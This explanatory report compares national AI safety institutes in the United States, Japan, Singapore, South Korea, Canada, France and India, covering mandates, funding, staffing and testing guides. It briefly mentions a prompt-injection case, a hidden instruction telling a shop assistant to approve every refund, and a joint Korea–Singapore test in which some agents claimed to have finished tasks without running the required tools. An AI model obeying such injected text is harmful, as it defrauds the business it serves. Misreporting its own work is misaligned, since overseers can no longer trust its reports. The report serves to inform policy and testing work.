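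The federation's other proposal is that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order has no public criteria, even though early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a security company or a bank. Under the proposal, an electricity network might qualify because many people depend on it, regardless of its political connections. This seems the easier of the two proposals to adopt. It requires no new assessors and reveals nothing about the classified tests, and NIST is good at writing public criteria.

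### A mandate that a president can rewrite

The executive branch created the institute and has since changed its purpose, its name and, informally, its reporting line. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have given the institute a firmer basis by establishing it in law, but Congress did not pass it before the session ended.

One small effect of such a law might have been to protect the centre's name. The terminology order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents", not words that Congress has written into law, so the president probably couldn't have used it to replace a name set in statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will keep calling the technology artificial intelligence in most cases.

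The same reasoning applies to parts of the mandate that matter more than the centre's name. A statute could require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation, or to tell Congress when a developer refused access. Such a duty would have given members of Congress something to enforce when they asked in August why the reports had stopped.

Compulsory powers are no more secure if they rest on an executive order. President Biden used one in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

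Setting up the institute by executive action had some advantages. The government didn't have to wait for Congress, and it could later shift the institute's attention to cyberattacks as models became better at them. Parts of the original arrangement, including the place in NIST and the agreements with developers, have lasted without a law, presumably because both administrations found them useful and cheap. A law would not have guaranteed good staff or a larger budget either, since Congress could establish the centre permanently and still give it $10 million a year.

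## How do Japan and Singapore divide guidance, testing and research?

Japan's AI Safety Institute collects methods for testing AI and publishes them as guides for companies. Much of the research it relies on comes from national laboratories. In Singapore, a university research centre holds the title of AI safety institute, while a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives companies guidance and testing software. Neither institute can order a company to do anything. In December 2025 Japan's prime minister called for the Japanese institute to grow from about 30 people to 200, and the government wants it to start testing frontier models itself.

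### A small office steered by twelve ministries

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japanese institute in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. It opened on 14 February 2024, according to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that also works on cybersecurity and runs exams for IT engineers. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency supervise IPA.

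Twelve ministries and agencies, from defence and the police to health and agriculture, have a say in what the institute does, according to Japan AISI's official overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). They meet in a liaison conference, run by the Cabinet Office, which works out the government's policy on AI safety. A second committee, chaired by the institute's director, then decides on projects. Five public research bodies are partners, including IPA itself, the science institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics.

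Involving so many ministries makes sense because the health ministry has to deal with AI in hospitals and the transport ministry with AI in vehicles, and it would be wasteful for each to work out separately how to test a language model. But an office of 30 people can easily spend much of its time keeping twelve ministries informed.

Japan AISI is even smaller than its staff numbers suggest. The 30 or so people it had in March 2026 included part-timers, and some also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of SOMPO, an insurance group. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It admits that it is hard to respond quickly because its partners have different rules on handling information and it has several layers of governance. It also has trouble hiring, partly because of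 limits on civil servants' pay.

In December 2024, Japan AISI still said in its slides that it was not a research and development body. Its job was to survey others' work, examine ways of testing AI, draft standards and bring companies and researchers together. Laboratories did the research and development. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, built datasets for making language models' Japanese output safer, and Japan AISI supplied them to other countries under its own name.

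That statement has become less accurate. In September 2025 the institute released an open-source tool for companies to test their AI systems. By July 2026 it had replaced its six teams with three groups, including one for evaluation research. The overview published that month no longer included the sentence about R&D.

The tool is weaker evidence of a change than it looks. The institute's annual report says "we developed" it, but *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Cabinet Office of Japan's draft plan for strengthening the institute, describes such a tool as the work of the electronics company NEC and other contractors, published under the institute's name.

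### What the guides ask of a company

The institute's main product is a guide to evaluating AI safety, first published in September 2024. It is for companies that develop AI systems or build them into services, and it mostly covers systems based on large language models. A revision in March 2025 added models that handle images. The latest version, 1.20, adds AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some independence. It is dated 7 July 2026 on the guide's web page, Japan AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2024).

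Suppose a shop wants an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Under the guide, the manager in charge of the system normally evaluates it. People inside or outside the company who did not work on the system can also take part, which makes the result more objective.

The manager starts from a list of things to examine. The first ten apply to any system built on a language model:

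- harmful output
- false information and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended uses
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness, or stable behaviour when the input is strange
- data quality
- verifiability, or whether someone can check how the system was built and used

Japan AISI has two more evaluation perspectives for agents: autonomous behaviour and interaction with the outside world. To write them, it collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications, according to its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026).

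Each heading comes with sample questions, which the manager has to turn into tests. One question is whether the system refuses when somebody uploads a photo of a face and asks for the person's name and address. Another is whether it can recognise when a picture and a sentence are harmless separately but offensive together. The manager should check that an agent can reach only the information and tools it needs. The shop's assistant, for instance, needs access to orders but not staff salaries. The manager should also be able to see and stop risky actions such as deleting files.

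The shop can run these tests by using software, by attacking the system, or partly by reviewing its own management of the work. It should repeat them at suitable times, because the system and its uses will change. The sample questions have no pass mark, so two companies with the same result could make different decisions about launching.

The second guide covers red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AISI Guide to red teaming methodology on AI safety*, the institute adopted it on 25 September 2024 to help developers find and fix weaknesses. A typical attack on the shop's assistant would be a hidden instruction to approve every refund. A defence that catches the instruction as typed text may miss the same words inside an image, so a red team should try both. In March 2025 the institute added detailed procedures and a sample report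 from a trial on a prototype system. This was sensible, because a company new to red-teaming needs to see what a finished exercise looks like.

Neither guide has legal force. Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10)* (2025) offers concepts that companies "can refer to", and its stated aims include wider use of AI. Digital Policy Alert files the red-teaming guide under "testing requirement", which is misleading because no company has to follow it. A guide could still bind a supplier if, for example, a hospital wrote it into their contract.

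The guides also belong to a larger set of voluntary rules, the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries publish. The institute and METI run the study group that updates these guidelines, and the latest version came out in March 2026. The institute has written further guides on data quality, responding to AI incidents and appointing a chief AI officer.

Its influence on standards is less visible but may last longer. Its staff chaired the committees that drafted Japanese versions of two international AI standards, and they serve as secretaries for Japan's participation in international committees.

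### What the AI law and the new money changed

Japan's AI law, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, is mainly meant to promote AI. The government has to draw up a basic plan and guidelines, investigate cases where AI harms people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice, according to an outline from FPCJ (2025), a centre that briefs foreign journalists in Japan. Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the law sets no fines for those that don't.

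The government holds these powers, and the institute's role is technical. The Cabinet Office wants it to support investigations under Article 16, for example into deepfakes, breaches of intellectual property rights or biased hiring software. If applicants complained that a hiring program unfairly rejected women, the institute could help test whether it was biased, and the government would decide how to deal with the company.

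The law's larger effect was indirect, through the basic plan it requires. The plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, called for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately and for technical evaluation of AI models. Four days earlier, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had set a target of 200 staff, explicitly to match Britain. A committee of her Liberal Democratic Party said that developers worldwide should have the institute test their frontier models before release.

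The government then set aside ¥8.8 billion for 2025 to strengthen the institute, 23 times the ¥380 million it had received in the supplementary budget for the 2024 fiscal year. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's draft plan, ¥8.8 billion is about $59 million, nearly six times what the American centre gets in a year.

This comparison makes Japan's institute look better funded than it is, though. A supplementary budget is a one-off, and the party committee asked for regular funding because the institute could not rely on supplementary money. Much of the money will also go to other organisations. Under METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), which covers some of the new work, funds pass from the Cabinet Office to METI, then to IPA, and then to private companies under contract. In return, the government expects at least one guide, a tool for testing agents, three datasets,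 an evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. Another part of the ¥8.8 billion goes to a national laboratory for research on robots that work alongside people.

Contracts will produce guides and datasets, but they may not fix the problems the Cabinet Office described in its April 2026 assessment of the institute. It said the institute could not build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations by itself, and used the national laboratories' results without directing their work. Nor did the institute check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up only producing guides for companies.

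This criticism seems a little unfair, since the institute was set up to survey and coordinate, which mostly involves writing documents. The criticism shows how much the government's expectations had changed in two years.

The draft plan now gives the institute four tasks: making "yardsticks" for AI, evaluating systems itself, collecting and sharing information about incidents, and leading international cooperation. Evaluating systems is the biggest change. In its first year the institute is to build a testing environment, then use it to evaluate models, including whether they help people make chemical or biological weapons. Until then the money for frontier models pays for preparatory studies, so Japan is still some way from doing what the British institute does.

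The staffing plan is slower than the prime minister's target. It calls for 60 people in the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and 100 by around fiscal year 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200. Ministries were to lend 13 officials by July 2026, for one or two years each. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, and three on security. Officials on such short loans may leave just as they become useful, but they would take what they had learned back to their ministries, which is one reason for the arrangement.

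In Japan, as in Britain, testing models before release will depend on developers' consent. On 29 October 2025 Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on sharing information, developing tools and benchmarks, and discussing future trends. The memorandum doesn't list early access to models, but the Cabinet Office hopes the institute will evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda.

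Cyberattacks have made Japan's work on AI risks more urgent. In June 2026 the government published a draft revision of its basic plan, only six months after the first version. The draft would increase cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* links the revision to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

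### Singapore's research centre and the agency beside it

Singapore put research and guidance in separate bodies from the start. IMDA launched AI Verify, a framework and software for testing AI systems, in May 2022. The publicly funded Digital Trust Centre opened at Nanyang Technological University a month later. Both predate ChatGPT, and neither began as a response to frontier models.

The centre first worked on "trust technologies", which let organisations use data without exposing it. One such method lets several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its patients' records on its own computers. In May 2024 the government designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. Its research now also covers testing models, designing safer ones, and detecting whether a picture or text came from an AI system.

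Choosing an existing centre saved time because it already had researchers, laboratories and a working relationship with IMDA. A university can also hire specialists from abroad without fitting them into civil service grades. The choice probably made it easier for the centre to publish openly too, because academics expect to.

Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists the centre's funding as S$10 million a year. This is probably the original S$50 million grant spread over five years, not additional money. If so, the centre took on a new role when it was designated, with no visible increase in funding, and the grant would run out around 2027.

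IMDA, by contrast, has its own statute, regulates telecoms and media, and promotes Singapore's digital industry. It does not use its regulatory powers to make companies take AI Verify tests. In 2023 it set up a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, and released the testing software as open source. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the foundation's first leading members. Their engineers know what is practical to test, but their membership also means that companies selling AI help to shape the tests.

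### One AI Verify assessment, step by step

Suppose a bank has a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. The bank installs AI Verify on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send customers' data or the model to IMDA.

The framework has eleven principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a broad one covering inclusive growth and the good of society and the environment. Most are too general to test directly, so AI Verify breaks each into outcomes the bank should achieve and steps that would help it do so.

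The bank then goes through the process checks. For human oversight, it might have to say whether an employee can overrule the model, and cite the written procedure as evidence. For data governance, it would document where the training data came from. These checks show that the bank has a procedure, but not that staff follow it.

Next come the technical tests, which cover three of the principles. Fairness is the easiest to show with numbers. The bank takes past customers whose outcome it knows and runs the model on them. Among those who repaid, it calculates for each group

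share approved = good payers whom the model approves ÷ all good payers.

If the model approves 800 of 1,000 reliable men (80%) and 340 of 500 reliable women (68%), a reliable woman is 12 percentage points less likely to get a loan than a reliable man.

The software can calculate this gap, but the bank has to decide whether the gap is acceptable and whether it is the right measure. The bank could instead compare what share of approved customers in each group later fail to repay. When the groups repay at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on both measures, so reducing one gap may widen the other. The test also leaves out anyone the bank wrongly turned down in the past, because the bank only has repayment records for people it lent to.

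The explainability test estimates how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. The bank may find that missed payments matter most, as it would expect, or that the model relies heavily on a customer's postcode, which the bank would need to justify. To test robustness, the software alters the input slightly and measures accuracy again. A model that is right 90% of the time on clean data but 70% after small changes would be risky to use on real application forms, which contain mistakes.

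Finally, AI Verify puts the answers and test results into a report, which the bank can show to customers, business partners or a regulator, or keep private. The report gives no overall pass or fail and does not certify that the model is safe. It is useful mainly because it presents the results in a standard form. Its main weakness is that the bank chose the model, the data and the evidence, and nobody outside has to check them.

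The original technical tests suit models that make predictions from tables or images, but are of little help with a chatbot, which can answer the same question in thousands of ways. The foundation has a separate open-source tool for large language models, Project Moonshot. The Japanese institute lists Moonshot among the tools it studied for its evaluation guide, alongside Britain's Inspect. IMDA has since extended the process checks to generative AI.

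### The five questions

| | Japan's institute | Digital Trust Centre | IMDA and AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by | Government decision, 2024 | Public grant, 2022; designation, 2024 | Statute for IMDA; AI Verify is an IMDA programme |
| Answers to | IPA and its two supervising ministries; twelve ministries and agencies steer | The university, with IMDA as partner | The digital ministry |
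| Main jobs | Guidance and standards; evaluation to follow | Research | Guidance and testing tools |
| Can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Telecoms and media companies, but nobody has to use AI Verify |
| Money and staff | About 30 people in March 2026; ¥8.8 billion in one-off funds | S$10 million a year | Part of a much larger agency |

In both Japan and Singapore, researchers invent methods and a public agency passes them on to companies. Japan's official safety institute is the public agency, whereas Singapore's is the Digital Trust Centre, which does the research. The Japanese institute therefore has more in common with Singapore's IMDA, as both write voluntary guidance, publish free testing software and work closely with companies. The Digital Trust Centre's counterparts in Japan are the laboratories that supply the institute, such as the National Institute of Informatics.

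This affects what each institute can contribute when they meet abroad, including in the joint tests they both take part in. Singapore can send people who develop test methods. Japan's delegates are better placed to say what their ministries and companies would accept, but may have to ask a laboratory about the details of an experiment.

Japan's Cabinet Office made a similar comparison in its draft plan, sorting other countries into three models. Britain and the United States build up the government's ability to test. The EU relies on law. Singapore, like Canada and South Korea, relies on open source and the research community to put safe AI into use. Japan wanted to combine the best of all three. Companies and researchers would help write the benchmarks, the government would be able to run tests itself, and the institute would advise on voluntary rules and laws.

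### Where each design is weak

A university centre can develop a good test that no company uses. Academics build careers on new results and get little credit for running the same test on every new model for years. Singapore depends on IMDA to turn research into tools, which works as long as IMDA and the centre work closely together. The centre also has a small budget and may have less standing than a ministry when it asks a developer for an unreleased model.

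The Japanese design has the opposite problem. The institute is good at reaching companies, but because it depends on others for its methods, it may find it hard to tell a good method from a poor one, or to revise a guide when a new kind of system appears. More than 30 organisations take part in its working groups on robots, healthcare and other subjects, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve its testing tool. But its pages on agents came out in July 2026, when agents were already common.

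Japan's planned certification scheme could address the main weakness of both countries' current tools, which is that companies assess themselves. The institute would supply benchmarks and technical knowledge, and a third party would check products. Buyers could trust such a certificate more than an AI Verify report that a company wrote about itself. But the scheme is still being studied, and its benchmarks would need private test data like that used in NIST's evaluation programme.

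The institute would also have to keep its testing somewhat independent of its work promoting AI. Its purpose in the draft plan is to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and its missions include spreading good AI products and making Japanese industry more competitive. A strict test that keeps a Japanese robot off the market would be good for safety but, in the short run, bad for those goals, and the plan doesn't specify which should take priority.

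The number of tasks is also a problem. The institute is to update its guides, build benchmarks for several industries, test frontier models, share news of cyberattacks and help emerging countries, with 60 people in the first year. One of the comments that the Cabinet Office recorded while preparing the draft was a request to set priorities that fit the institute's resources.

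## How did South Korea, Canada, France and India build institutes out of existing bodies?

Singapore turned an existing university centre into its safety institute. South Korea, Canada, France and India also built on existing bodies, but their expertise was spread across several places. Each of the four created a small coordinating unit that sets priorities, hands out tasks or money, and represents the country abroad. Existing laboratories, universities and agencies supply much of the expertise.

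Suppose a government wants to know whether chatbots give worse medical advice in Punjabi than in English. A core would choose the question, find a university with Punjabi-speaking doctors, pay for the study and pass the results to the health ministry. It would need hardly any scientists of its own, but it would have to know which outside researchers are good at what. It also couldn't make the university finish before the next model came out.

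The four institutes differ most in how much work their central bodies do themselves. South Korea's has its own testers, while France's has no separate legal status.

### South Korea's six testers

In October 2024 the Korean science ministry announced a safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory, with an office in the technology district of Pangyo (Asia Business Daily, *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*). It opened on 27 November, six months after the Seoul summit, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). Its job was to deal with risks from AI's technical limits, from misuse and from loss of control. The institute signed an agreement with 24 companies, universities and research bodies (Asia Business Daily, *Global Solidarity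 and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*).

South Korea's institute does more of its own testing than its counterparts in Canada, France and India, but with very few people. In September 2026 its evaluation office had seven staff, one of whom worked on law and norms, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). The other six tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or gave out dangerous biological information, and whether users could get round the models' safeguards. They had five servers with graphics chips for running AI models, two of them rented from a commercial cloud. The office of Lee Jeong-heon, the lawmaker who obtained these figures, doubted that this was enough to test the largest models properly.

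Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, about one every twelve days. A small team can keep up that pace if it mostly gives models a fixed list of questions and marks the answers. Testing agents takes longer. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that testers now have to watch an agent use several tools in a simulated environment until it finishes a task, and repeat the run many times, which takes more computing power and money.

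Some of the institute's work is specifically for Korean users. A model can get different safety scores in Korean and in English, so a good result from a foreign test doesn't show that it is safe in Korea. The institute has evaluated models from the government's project to build Korean foundation models, and has helped check AI systems before the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly used them.

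As in Britain, the institute needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. Kim said companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, and that access is a problem still to be solved through diplomacy and new rules. The institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, and the science ministry signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic that spring and summer. These reportedly cover shared methods, Korean-language tests and attacks on agents to find their weaknesses. They evidently don't guarantee early access, because Kim was still asking for it five months later.

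### Can the Korean institute publish a bad result?

For its first year and a half, the institute published very little about what it found. Its list of the 42 models, released in May 2026, gave their names and the kinds of test but no data. But in June, according to ZDNet Korea, it published a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore. The two institutes gave AI agents ordinary tasks and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. Agents that were good at their tasks were not reliably good at protecting data, and some said they had finished a job when they had not run the tools it required. The report identified the models only as A, B and C, so it is useful to researchers but doesn't help a company choose between them.

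Kim said the institute would now publish as much as possible unless the company refused, and might withhold a model's name if the company asked. This is better than a bare list, but it lets developers block publication, and those with the worst results have the most reason to do so. The institute could at least name the companies that refuse.

People in the industry suspected that the institute had kept quiet partly because its scores would show how far Korean models were behind foreign ones. The institute's host, ETRI, belongs to the science ministry, which also runs the project that pays for some of those Korean models. A poor score would therefore embarrass the ministry. This is a conflict of interest, although nobody has shown that the ministry suppressed a result.

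### What the AI Basic Act changed

Of the four countries, only South Korea has a general AI law that provides for its institute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the law as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), which gives its effective date as 22 January 2026. The institute had been open for almost 14 months by then.

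The law, usually called the AI Basic Act, called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate a safety institute that would study AI risks and cooperate with others, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The OECD describes the institute as a specialised body for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI. In the amended text, published in English by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), Article 12 is devoted to the safety institute, and the article before it covers a separate AI Policy Center. The first amendment also gave a national AI research institute a legal basis, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Korea has thus divided safety, policy support and general AI research among three bodies, while Ethiopia put most of this work in one.

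The institute's place in the law makes it harder for a future minister to drop it quietly, but has not made it independent or given it control over developers. In November Kim said that the institute neither approves nor stops releases. It supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous feature. The Act requires foreign AI companies operating in Korea to name a local representative to deal with the government, but this requirement doesn't oblige them to hand over a model.

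Lee wants to amend the Act to give the institute its own budget and control over hiring, because he thinks that as a branch of ETRI it can't recruit enough specialists or evaluate models independently. This seems sensible, because it would loosen the institute's ties to the ministry without making its testers responsible for enforcement, though it wouldn't solve the access problem.

His idea competes with many others. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendments to the Act that lawmakers proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Somebody would have to test a model before the state could reasonably designate it, and the institute is the obvious candidate.

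The institute is also taking on more work with the public. It plans to open a portal, perhaps in early 2027, where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. On 12 November, the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report errors and risks. Public reports could reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but someone has to check them, and the institute's six testers are already busy.

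### Canada's grants

Canada's institute began with a budget decision and a minister's announcement, not a law of its own. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) dates the launch to 12 November 2024 and sets out how the institute works. An office in the federal innovation department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries. Research then goes through two channels:

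- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation that already ran the national AI strategy, funds projects that researchers propose.
- The National Research Council, the government's own research body, carries out projects that the government asks for, in cybersecurity for example, or with institutes abroad.

The plan was also to draw on researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montréal and Amii in Edmonton, Canada's national AI institutes. All three existed long before the safety institute and have other work.

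CIFAR received C$27 million of the C$50 million, so researchers outside government have a large say in what Canada studies. The programme's directors told Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, that it would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival. Its subjects include disinformation, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, as well as bias and discrimination, which the British institute has excluded.

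The directors also have posts at institutes that do the research. Catherine Régis is at Mila and Nicolas Papernot is at Vector, and the programme's account of its first year includes projects at both. The people who help set the priorities are therefore close to some of those who benefit from them. Outside reviewers can reduce this problem, but it is hard to avoid in a country where so many AI researchers work at a few places.

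CIFAR announced the first ten grants in June 2025, each worth C$100,000 for one year, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme had put C$2.4 million into 12 projects by the end of 2025. If the ten grants are among the 12, the other two projects shared about C$1.4 million. These were probably two research networks launched that November, one on AI-made evidence in court and one on inequality between languages.

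That was about 9% of CIFAR's money. If CIFAR, like the institute as a whole, has five years to spend it, an even pace would have been C$5.4 million a year. Research grants normally start slowly because researchers need time to apply and hire people, but the delay shows that existing experts aren't always free to start work right away.

Vector contributed a study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Mila's AI Safety Studio works on the risks of companion chatbots and on safeguards for vulnerable users. Another project is building a tool to help civil society groups detect organised disinformation. All of this research is useful, but most of it isn't British-style testing. When the institute opened, its mandate included testing, but the government had not decided which risks to check for or whether to ask for models before release, a senior official told The Logic.

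Canada is better placed than the other three to publish an unwelcome result, at least through CIFAR. Academics need to publish for their careers, and they can test a released model without its developer's permission. CIFAR directs this academic research, so a minister who disliked a finding would have to pressure a separate organisation and then a university. However, the government orders the National Research Council's projects and could presumably decide what to release from them.

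Canada also relies on Britain. Its institute joined the British-led Alignment Project in July 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was in London on 13 October 2026 to renew the two countries' partnership on AI security (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). The timing was awkward but useful because Britain had just recovered its own access to new American models.

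### France's institute without a legal body

France went furthest in not creating anything new. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) brings four existing bodies together without a new legal structure, as Campus France explains:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
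- PEReN, a centre of technical experts on digital regulation

France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025. According to InDiplomacy, two offices lead it: the prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise. France 2030, a state investment plan, supports it.

INESIA has no legal personality, so presumably one of its members or leading ministries has to hire people and sign agreements with developers on its behalf. This makes INESIA cheap and easy to set up, but also easy to abandon, since its four members would carry on without it.

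The members brought a lot of experience. According to LNE (2025), LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots. Many of those systems were presumably much simpler than today's frontier models, but measuring larger systems still involves difficulties such as choosing fair test data and checking that a second laboratory would get the same result.

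Two of the four, LNE and Inria, had already agreed in May 2024 to set up an AI evaluation programme, partly to help put the EU's AI Act into practice. This may be why the 2024 typology of safety institutes included France months before INESIA existed.

The secretariat and the enterprise directorate steer INESIA together, so they have the most influence over what it tests. The secretariat will worry about attacks and sabotage, while the directorate also wants French companies to grow. They would easily agree to look for backdoors in a foreign model, but would find it harder to agree on a test that might embarrass a promising French developer. The structure doesn't make clear whose view would prevail.

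If INESIA's members must agree on what it publishes, an agency or ministry that dislikes a finding can also delay its publication. But members have their own channels and can publish under their own names, so an Inria researcher could still publish a paper that the economy ministry dislikes. ANSSI is less likely to do that because the secretariat that helps lead INESIA is also its parent body.

INESIA's members produced joint work before they had an institute to coordinate them. In February 2025, a week after INESIA was announced, ANSSI presented an analysis of the cyber risks of AI systems, with recommendations for reducing them. It had 19 foreign co-signers and five French ones, including Inria, LNE and PEReN, the other three members of INESIA. INESIA itself did not sign and was probably too new to have contributed.

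### India's hub and its cells

India announced its institute at almost the same time as France. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), published on 31 January, describes a hub at the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. Universities, research bodies and companies join the hub to take up projects. The government again used a ministerial announcement to set up the institute. IndiaAI, which runs the programme, is a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology.

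The government told the upper house of parliament in December 2024 that it had consulted companies, academics and civil society about the design (Rajya Sabha (2024)). A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) publication reported that Indians who doubted the need for such an institute saw safety institutes as rule-making bodies, and that industry feared having one more office to deal with. Most institutes abroad make no binding rules, but the fear may help to explain why India chose a loose network, which looks less like a regulator than a large office in Delhi would.

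IndiaAI's call for partners, published in May 2025, explains how the network should operate. A university, company, startup or government agency applies and describes what it could do. If IndiaAI accepts the application, the partner sets up a "cell" that serves as part of the institute, and the institute assigns work to each cell. The call includes terms for grants-in-aid, so partners can expect public money.

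The mandate is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write frameworks and guidelines that fit India, train people and prepare the country for more advanced AI. It emphasises inclusion and research "relevant to the developing world". Language is a large part of this, and Kim's point about Korean applies even more to India, whose constitution lists 22 languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil or Bhojpuri, and few foreign laboratories are likely to check whether it does.

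Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting edge solutions* describes several projects under the IndiaAI Mission. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur is to build a system that detects cloned voices in real time. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are to measure gender bias in language models for agriculture and make their data public. This could catch a model that assumes every farmer is a man and gives worse advice to women. Such bias is a more ordinary danger than a biological weapon, but it could affect a great many people. A company and a university in Dharwad are to build Anvil, a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses.

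The institute decides what its cells work on, so the ministry has more control over research than the Canadian government has over CIFAR's projects. A cell that wants more work has a reason not to embarrass the ministry. Companies can be cells too, so the institute will have to make sure that none of them judges its own products or a competitor's. The promise to publish the agriculture data is encouraging because outsiders could use it to repeat the test, whatever the result.

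India's institute has made slow progress. IndiaAI extended the deadline for partners by a month, to July 2025. In March 2026 the official magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute "is working to build" safety and trust and that tools were still in development. Some likely partners were already active, though. The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras worked with the IndiaAI Mission on an international meeting about safe AI, held in Chennai before India's AI summit (Digital India's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave*).

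### Was it quicker and cheaper?

Using existing bodies was certainly cheaper. The Korean institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won, roughly $6 million. Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, or about $7 million. The data Lee obtained, reported by 김, compare Korea with the countries that built up larger teams:

| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Budget, billion won |
|---|---|---|---|
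| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | not given | 8.9 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, later 200 | over 80, after a supplementary budget |
| United States | 34 | 80 | about 23 |
| United Kingdom | about 200, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 122 |

The staff figures aren't quite comparable, because the Korean one counts only the people who test models. The American budget is also higher than the $10 million the Associated Press reported, so the two figures may count different things. But the gap with Britain is too large for these details to matter. The British institute gets nearly 14 times as much money and has priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources.

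It is less clear that using existing bodies saved time. South Korea's institute opened six months after the Seoul summit, and Canada's opened about seven months after the April 2024 budget that funded it. Britain, which hired a new team, also took about seven months from announcing its taskforce to opening its institute. France was quick because it had little to set up, and India was still building its network more than a year after the announcement.

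The best argument for building an institute out of existing bodies is that they already have the experts. No new institute could have hired people with LNE's 15 years of experience in measuring AI, and a ministry in Ottawa would have struggled to attract the researchers who work at Mila. These people can also keep their jobs, their students and their freedom to publish. For questions that take a year or more, such as how companion chatbots affect vulnerable users, funding researchers where they already work is probably better than moving them into a government office.

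Grant funding works less well when a government needs an answer within days. A developer may offer a new model only a week before release, which is too little time for a one-year grant to help. In Canada the department oversees the agenda, CIFAR pays many of the researchers, and the researchers answer to their universities. If a dangerous model came out unchecked, each could reasonably say that checking it was someone else's job. Responsibility is much clearer in South Korea, which has one institute with one director, but he has only six people to do the work.

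More money would help Korea, but the science ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, compared with over 6 trillion on AI performance and infrastructure, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The institute is only one part of the safety and trust budget. Kim has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

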